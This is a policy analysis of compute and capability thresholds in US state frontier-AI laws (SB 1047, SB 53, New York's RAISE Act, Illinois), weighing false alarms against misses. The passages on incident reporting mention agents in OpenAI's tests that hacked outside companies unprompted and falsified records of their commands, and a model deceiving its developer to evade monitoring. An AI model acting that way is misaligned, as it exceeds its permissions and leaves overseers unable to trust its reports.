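Benchmark scores are the most direct measure of dangerous capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues compare them to the US limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories test directly. But AI researchers, unlike chemists measuring lead, do not yet agree on which tests to trust. Scores also come too late to trigger duties about how a developer chooses its training data.

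A threshold based on distance behind the frontier adjusts automatically as AI improves. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. That gap can be measured, at least for particular skills. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

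But a relative measure can miss dangerous models. A model that can break into hospital computer systems may eventually fall more than a year behind the best model and escape the rule while it is still dangerous. If progress stalled, a definition that required models to outperform those of a year before might cover very few. Coverage also depends on whether the comparison includes models that are not on sale, because outsiders cannot measure how far others lag behind a model that a company keeps for internal use.

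SB 1047 included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. Training cost is familiar to accountants, and a cost threshold excludes developers who could not afford much compliance work, but the cost of training a model varies with prices. The model in the earlier calculation would take about 17 million chip-hours to train. That would cost about $33 million at $2 per chip-hour and about $108 million at $6.50, so the same model could fall below or above the threshold. Legislators can reduce this problem by fixing the price used in the calculation, but they must still specify whether salaries and failed experiments count.

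Company revenue is a good measure of who can afford to comply with heavy duties but a poor way to identify dangerous models. A new company may train a powerful model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with high revenue may only be experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. Revenue makes more sense as a second condition, to spare small firms the heaviest duties once another measure has identified a powerful model.

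Officials can designate models that no numerical threshold covers. Under the EU Act, they can consider a model's size, data, test results and number of users, including whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use it. A scientific panel can also alert them to a model that may pose a systemic risk. Like Schauer's police officer who may decide what counts as safe driving, these officials can respond to the facts of each case, but their discretion leaves companies less certain. Officials must also learn about the model in time, which is unlikely if the developer has told nobody outside the company that it exists.

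### The 2024 dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024 researchers disagreed publicly about whether compute was a good enough proxy to use at all. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute was a crude measure of risk, but argued that regulators could use it as a first filter for models that deserved closer examination. Other evidence, such as capability tests, would then determine which precautions a developer had to take.

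Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, since small models were overtaking larger ones and developers could improve a model after its main training. A fixed threshold would therefore soon be out of date. If governments used compute at all, she preferred a threshold that was adjusted as new models were released, combined with other measures of risk.

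Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* supported using compute thresholds as a first filter soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It argued that without a threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which start-ups could not afford. Other proxies, such as the number of users, would be available only after release. The article also argued that a company would be very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its compute.

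Much of Hooker's criticism applies to using compute as a final measure of risk, which Heim and Koessler did not recommend. Her objection to a fixed number is harder to answer, because a filter prevents regulators from testing the models that fall below it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that compute should never be the only threshold and may work best as an initial screen. Toh and Jain went further in 2026, proposing that high compute could place a model in a stricter category, and that a low-compute model could also be placed there if tests showed dangerous abilities.

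Transformer had similarly suggested extending the rule to any model with abilities like those of models above the line, which it admitted was "a bit of a fudge". Finding such models requires testing the small ones, and the filter exists mainly to avoid that expense. A short public benchmark could reduce the cost if regulators reserved full tests for models that did well on it, but a developer that wanted to avoid those tests would then have a reason to keep its model's score low.

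## California's SB 1047, its veto and the state laws that followed

The California legislature passed SB 1047, which set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, criticising the threshold. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with the same threshold but much lighter duties.

### The models and harms SB 1047 covered

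The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) classed a new model as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model, meaning one trained further on additional data, also counted if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have estimated these costs from average cloud prices, so a discount on chips would not have exempted a company's model.

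A model had to meet both the compute threshold and the cost threshold, so coverage depended partly on the price of computing. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the cost thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

The bill also covered copies of these models, including copies connected to other software. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even though removing a model's safeguards can cost only a few hundred dollars. This gap might not have mattered much, because the developer's safety plan had to deal with such changes, and a court could still have found that the original model enabled the harm.

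Computing power and cost were only proxies for the danger the bill was aimed at, which it called "critical harm". This meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if its conduct would have been one of certain crimes for a human;
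- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 used the amount and cost of computation as a proxy for capability to decide which developers had duties, and it based the level of care they owed on the risk of critical harm. Neither test depended on anyone's intent, so a developer that meant no harm could still have broken the law by failing to take reasonable care.

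### Duties before training and before release

Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-funded attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for the risk of critical harm, how it would allow for later changes to the model, and when it would shut the model down. Senior staff would have had to make sure the company followed the protocol, and the public would have seen a redacted copy.

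The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which the developer of an open-weight model would have been unable to shut down. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as it might if a power company relied on the model.

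A developer had further duties before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. Traceability is particularly useful for agents. For example, when Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, it did not know whose model was responsible.

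The bill would have barred a developer from releasing or using a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It did not say what probability of a catastrophe was unreasonable, so developers would have had to judge that themselves, knowing that a court might later disagree.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

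The attorney general could have sued over violations and sought damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury or property loss, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. For a training run that cost $140 million, the maximum would have been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. Because an imminent threat was enough, the state could have sought these penalties before a catastrophe occurred.

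Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models, but the comparison would not have been decisive. It would have given developers some guidance, though it might also have helped a careless company if the rest of the industry was careless too.

### Newsom's two objections

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and thought the state might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing. He presented the key question as whether the cost and amount of computation or a system's actual risks should trigger regulation.

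Newsom objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, or used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", he wrote, as long as a large system performed them. He also objected that it left out smaller, specialised models, which might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so. He argued that a law covering only the biggest models could therefore give the public a "false sense of security".

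The objection about use implies that the bill covered too much, while the objection about small models implies that it covered too little. No change to the threshold could have answered both. Raising it would have exempted more large models that do routine work but also missed more small models, and lowering it would have done the reverse.

The objections are consistent if Newsom wanted a rule based on each system's actual risk. Such a rule could exempt a large model that only drafts letters and cover a small one that designs pathogens. But someone would have to assess every model, large or small, and a compute threshold exists largely to avoid that work. Newsom did not say who should do it. He asked for a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month on specific, known AI risks.

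### Supporters' answers and the suspicion of politics

Courthouse News reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the veto a setback for people who believe AI developers need oversight. He argued that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

Supporters also had an answer in the bill's text. Newsom wrote that regulation had to keep pace with the technology, and the bill required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year. This answer is incomplete because the agency could not have removed the $100 million cost condition, so a small model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute figure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar criticism, that the bill could become obsolete because nobody could add other measures to the threshold.

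Supporters could reply that a general-purpose model is not used in one fixed setting, and that its developer has to protect it from theft however customers use it.

Some supporters doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe "for a second" that Newsom had found the bill not comprehensive enough. Mowshowitz found it easier to believe that Newsom had responded to heavy lobbying and made a political calculation.

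Circumstantial evidence supports this suspicion. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). CBS News reported that start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, and that Newsom had told a software conference earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

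In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, takes no account of where people use a model, and leaves out smaller models. He had criticized these features when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests they may not have been decisive. But he had also objected to the strictness of SB 1047's standards, and SB 53 is much less strict. The public record is therefore also consistent with him sincerely thinking that a crude trigger was good enough for light duties but not for heavy ones.

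### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report on how California should govern generative AI. Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders can check those disclosures. The tools they suggested included whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting incidents. They took no position on any particular bill.

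The report partly supported each side of the argument over SB 1047. It advised lawmakers to consider modelling and simulations as well as harms that had already happened, which helps the case for acting before a catastrophe. For thresholds, it recommended a way to update the number and, when necessary, change what is measured, whereas SB 1047 would have let its agency change only the number.

Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), sets two levels of duty. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model they release, covering basics such as its intended uses. Those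 that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties.

The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's large model is not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intends to use. This addresses the worry that rules for large models would burden small firms that adapt them, and does so more simply than SB 1047 did.

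Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it manages risks from using models internally. The law therefore involves capabilities at two stages, first through the compute threshold the state sets to decide when the law applies, and then through the capability thresholds each company sets for its own precautions.

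A company that fails to follow its framework violates the law, so a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's can become binding. The company may still revise the policy, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Under this arrangement, legislators do not have to write capability tests that may soon be out of date, but cautious companies have a legal reason to promise as little as possible.

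#### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

Some of the industry opposed even this law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the final bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists amendments the legislature made to meet objections. These raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

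The amendments also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. This moved the bill away from Newsom's position in 2024, when he criticised SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

Another amendment removed independent audits. The committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53*, had explained that audits would start only in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Anthropic supported the final bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. Three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature made further changes, though the committee noted that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest amendments.

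### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature had passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), that version defined a frontier model mainly as SB 1047 had, by a combination of more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. It also forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

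Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how much of the act's text was replaced with California's. The changes also removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

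The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds a rule that a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. This resembles a licence, but the act gives officials no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

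Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed one that requires annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states' laws use the same core template. The table compares these laws with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Illinois act |
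|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line | None, but training had to cost more than $100 million | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Catastrophic risk | "Critical harm": mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
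| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, report incidents within 15 days | California's duties, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus an ownership statement | New York's duties, plus an independent audit every year |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
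| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | Ownership statement from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |

In all three laws, the deaths or damage must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or certain serious crimes. The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with little revenue has duties but does not face these fines.

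The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. But a developer whose framework sets a dangerously high threshold can still pass the audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law and that framework require. Under SB 1047, the auditor would also have had to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

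### What the states dropped

None of the three laws forbids a developer from releasing a dangerous model if the developer's own framework allows it. They contain no general duty of reasonable care and no requirement to be able to shut a model down. They also omit SB 1047's duties to make a model's actions traceable and to identify large cloud customers. The attorney general cannot use these laws to recover damages after a catastrophe, although other laws may allow it.

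SB 53 also changed the range of harms covered. SB 1047 covered a cyberattack on critical infrastructure whether the model acted alone or gave a human attacker precise instructions. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, though the target no longer has to be critical infrastructure. Suppose the fraudster in Case 1 moved on from one clinic to a hospital network and supervised his agent at every step. Damage of $1 billion would probably have counted under SB 1047 but might not under SB 53.

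SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrower than the one in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The agents in OpenAI's July tests broke into outside companies on their own, which might well have met that description if the models were above the thresholds. Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the known damage in July was small.

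SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Some of the July agents falsified records of their commands, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the company and the state could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had to report.

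### Why lighter duties made the trigger acceptable

An overinclusive trigger does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. Suppose a large company trains a model above the compute threshold that turns out to be good only at translation. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 would cover it. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to build a shutdown system and write a detailed protocol before it could know that the model was harmless, and then pay for yearly audits. Under SB 53, it must apply its safety framework and publish a report.

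Most of the companies affected were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. According to the bill's findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, although not all gave consistent or sufficient information. Requiring them to continue cost them little and prevented competitors from saving money by publishing nothing. A duty to publish is also more predictable than a duty of reasonable care, because a company can tell whether it has posted a document but can't be sure in advance what a court will consider an unreasonable risk.

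The maximum penalties are much lower under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a first penalty of up to $100 million under SB 1047, but faces at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Because SB 53's duties are light, it matters less that the law covers large models doing harmless work. That addresses one of Newsom's objections, but not his concern about dangerous models below the threshold. Their developers don't have to publish anything under SB 53, and the public may still have the false sense of security he feared in 2024.

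The change in duties probably does not fully explain the change in politics. The expert report gave Newsom recommendations he had requested, and the revenue threshold reassured smaller companies. Some large companies also became more willing to accept regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but both it and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed with broad bipartisan support, according to the Daily Herald. That law requires independent audits, so audits alone cannot explain OpenAI's earlier opposition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

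The veto is weak evidence against capability triggers. Newsom rejected a bill that combined a compute threshold with a duty of care, a ban on some releases and large penalties, and he later accepted the same threshold without those other provisions. The veto does suggest that a crude proxy such as compute is harder to defend when it triggers heavier duties. It provides little evidence about triggers based on direct tests of what a model can do, because SB 1047 used such an assessment only after a model had met its compute and cost thresholds.

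The laws that followed are not strong evidence for the threshold either. New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions, which makes compliance easier for companies but means the three legislatures did not arrive at 10²⁶ independently. All three adopted the figure with little experience of how well it separates dangerous models from harmless ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

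## Capability triggers that catch too much or too little

California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but nobody knows how many dangerous models fall below it or how many harmless ones lie above it. Harmless models that a trigger catches are false alarms, and dangerous models that it fails to catch are misses. Moving a threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other, so drafters have to decide how much of each they can accept for the duty being triggered.

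### Why a reporting duty can tolerate more errors than a ban

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A trigger that catches 20 models, 8 of them dangerous, produces 12 false alarms and misses 2 dangerous models. These numbers are invented, as are the costs below.

The trigger classifies 986 of the 1,000 models correctly, but a trigger that caught nothing would classify 990 correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because dangerous models are rare, so legislators have to weigh the dangerous models a trigger misses separately from the safe ones it catches. They might compare this trigger with a narrower and a wider one.

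| Trigger | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Wide | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

Replacing the middle trigger with the wide one covers 80 more models, of which 2 are dangerous. Suppose each dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If each covered model requires a safety report that costs $200,000, the 80 extra reports cost $16 million. Even if reporting prevents only a tenth of the expected damage, it saves $200 million in expectation, so the wide trigger is well worth having.

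If the duty is a ban on release, the result reverses. Suppose each banned model costs its developer and customers $500 million. The 80 extra bans then cost $40 billion and prevent at most $2 billion of expected damage. They would break even only if each of the two dangerous models had a 20% chance of causing the disaster. Someone who thinks the risk is that high can consistently support a much wider ban, so people who disagree about whether a ban is too broad may be disagreeing about probabilities that nobody can measure.

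False alarms under a reporting duty also have some value as evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave society exposed, and presents SB 53's disclosure duties as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But in the example, developers report the 12 harmless models and not the 2 missed ones, so officials will learn that a threshold is too low much sooner than that it is too high.

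By this reasoning, California's duty to report incidents is too narrow, because reporting takes little effort and could have a wide trigger. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Lowering the compute threshold would not have changed that result, because the incident fell short on the amount of harm. Recommendations described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would match each trigger to the severity of the measure, by expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown only in an emergency.

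Legislators can also use a wide trigger and a narrow one in sequence, as in Transformer's proposal to use compute as a first filter. In the example, the wide trigger would send 100 models for testing. If the tests identified 9 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly failed 5 of the 90 harmless ones, the ban would cover 14 models, with 5 false alarms and 1 miss. This would produce fewer errors of both kinds than the middle trigger, but it requires 100 tests and depends on their accuracy.

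The US government tried something similar in the summer of 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow for capability assessments, then released it to the public on 9 July. Under this arrangement, a developer loses time to a false alarm but not the whole value of the model.

### One skill for repairing and attacking

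False alarms are hard to avoid with general-purpose models because harmless and harmful tasks often require the same skill. Suppose a clinic's booking system does not check the length of a patient's name, so someone can run commands on the server by entering an overlong one. To find this flaw, a model has to read the code, notice the missing check and write a name that exploits it. The clinic's programmer needs that working example to confirm the flaw and check the repair, while the fraudster in Case 1 needs it to get in. A test of whether the model can produce the example will give the same score regardless of who plans to use it.

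Drafters could aim the test at skills that attackers need more than defenders do, such as moving through a network unnoticed. This would help only partly, because companies hire security firms to imitate attackers in this way.

The accountant in Case 4 wants neither to repair nor to attack, but a capability trigger covers her model because it is also the fraudster's. Developers may find it difficult to give her a good assistant that is bad at hacking, because abilities tend to improve together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicted scores with the formula

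score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average, even though a single number represented all of each model's abilities.

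If hacking follows the same pattern, a model that becomes much better at ordinary office work will usually become better at hacking too. The pattern has exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images, so developers have some control over what their models are good at.

Supporters of capability triggers reply that the duty falls once, on the developer, rather than on each user. MultiState (2025) describes SB 53 as shifting the focus of regulation from AI users to developers. If testing and reporting cost a developer $5 million and its model has 10 million users, that comes to 50 cents a user.

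This reply is strong when the developer can perform the duty alone, for example by testing a model or guarding it against theft. It is weaker when the developer can comply only by limiting what users do. A law that requires a model to refuse hacking requests affects the clinic's programmer as well as the fraudster, and a law that bans the model also takes it away from the accountant. Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their hacking ability. Such a restriction can also keep a model from people who would have used it to fix software.

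The reply also holds only if the developer has paying customers. A research group that gives its model away cannot recover $5 million at 50 cents a user, and might not release the model at all.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations now appears to leave out some of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in training. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

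The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so these models fall below it even by the law's own method of counting. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computing power. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law defines a frontier model by that model's own training, so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the models below the threshold.

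The main reason a fixed threshold misses more models over time is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train them. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. What took 10²⁶ operations one year would then take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next:

10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

The table continues the calculation for three years. The costs assume chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

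| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 |

The later rows are less certain than the first two because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In the paper's example, which uses made-up numbers, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Savings may therefore shrink as training runs get smaller. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, half the estimated rate, the requirement would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, about a tenth of the state threshold.

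Progress can also produce more false alarms at the same threshold. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with 10²⁶ operations, even if the models are good only at harmless work. If a legislature never changes the threshold, the law may therefore cover more harmless models and also miss more dangerous ones.

#### Gains from reinforcement learning

Other measures of training have similar gaps. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each laboratory would promise not to push the loss below a set level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied that this measure leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

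Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the same index, well below o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the companies measured loss on different text and the index scores came from different test set-ups. Still, a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

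A trigger based on loss might also cause false alarms. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability have not sped up as much. Researchers do not agree on why, so for now a sudden fall in loss is weak evidence of an equally sudden rise in danger.

#### Computing power added after training

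A training total also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model, for example to run a thousand copies of an agent for a week. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the shift towards this kind of computing made the EU AI Act's thresholds "onerous and confusing" soon after legislators added them.

Transformer suggested that a threshold could also count the computing power used when a model runs. But a developer cannot know before release how much its customers will use. A total for all customers would also be misleading, since a bank that uses a model to sort millions of letters may need far more computing power than a criminal attacking one clinic. A limit on the computing power used for a single task would be better targeted, though it would still cover a scientist working on a hard proof.

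#### Small specialised models

Some models could be dangerous without being good at many things. Biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones, such as a protein that attaches to a virus. The same capability might help someone design a more harmful toxin, although that person would still have to make it in a laboratory. These tools can be much smaller than general-purpose models because they don't need to learn languages, law or programming.

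SB 53 does not cover tools that design only proteins, however much computing power they use, because it applies only to general-purpose models. The warning about smaller models in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is also only about foundation models. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring these tools under the law unless the legislature also changed the definition to include specialized models.

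### What each remedy makes worse

Legislators have four main ways to correct a threshold that no longer matches the danger. Each reduces one type of error but somewhat increases the other.

| Remedy | Error it mainly reduces | Error it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the threshold | Misses | False alarms |
| Indexing it to the frontier | False alarms among older models | Misses among models that have fallen behind |
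| Official designation | Misses below the threshold | Misses before officials act, and false alarms if they are too cautious |
| Exemptions | False alarms | Misses among exempt developers and uses |

#### Lowering the threshold

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a bill drafted by Anthropic would classify models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he later said leading models were about 100 times above this threshold, and that compliance costs could favour the best-funded laboratories.

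Kaplan's disclosure weakens part of this objection, because several leading models were evidently trained with less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations that Sacks takes as typical. But Sacks is right about the trend. Under the assumptions in the table above, training with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the price will probably fall.

How much this matters again depends on the duty. Anthropic's proposal would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A start-up just above 10²⁵ operations would therefore be unlikely to face a ban, but it would still have to comply with the bill's other requirements, which could be expensive.

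A legislature can also lower the threshold for one field. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This addresses specialised models directly, but training at that level costs only about $140,000 on the same assumptions, so the threshold could cover many university projects with no dangerous use.

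California's November recommendations go further and would set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing. If officials applied these standards to every model, no risky model would be missed because it fell below a threshold, but nearly every company would be covered unnecessarily.

#### Indexing to the frontier

A threshold can instead move with the best models, as in the one-year definition from Brundage and colleagues. On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a rule could cover any model within 0.55 units of the best model.

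In late 2025 the leader was GPT-5, at 2.65 units, and o3 was at 2.51. If the trend continued, the leader would reach 3.06 about nine months later, and the rule would no longer cover o3, even though it was just as capable as before. Dropping o3 is reasonable if the duty is to look for new dangers, since testers have already had time to study it, but it is a mistake if the danger is already known.

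An indexed rule can also catch harmless models, because it always covers the leading model. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so a rule meant for one or two leading developers could cover most of the industry's large developers. Transformer left open whether thresholds should rise, to cover only the frontier, or fall, as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. Regulators may need both an indexed threshold for tests that look for new abilities and a fixed one for precautions against known dangers.

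#### Official designation

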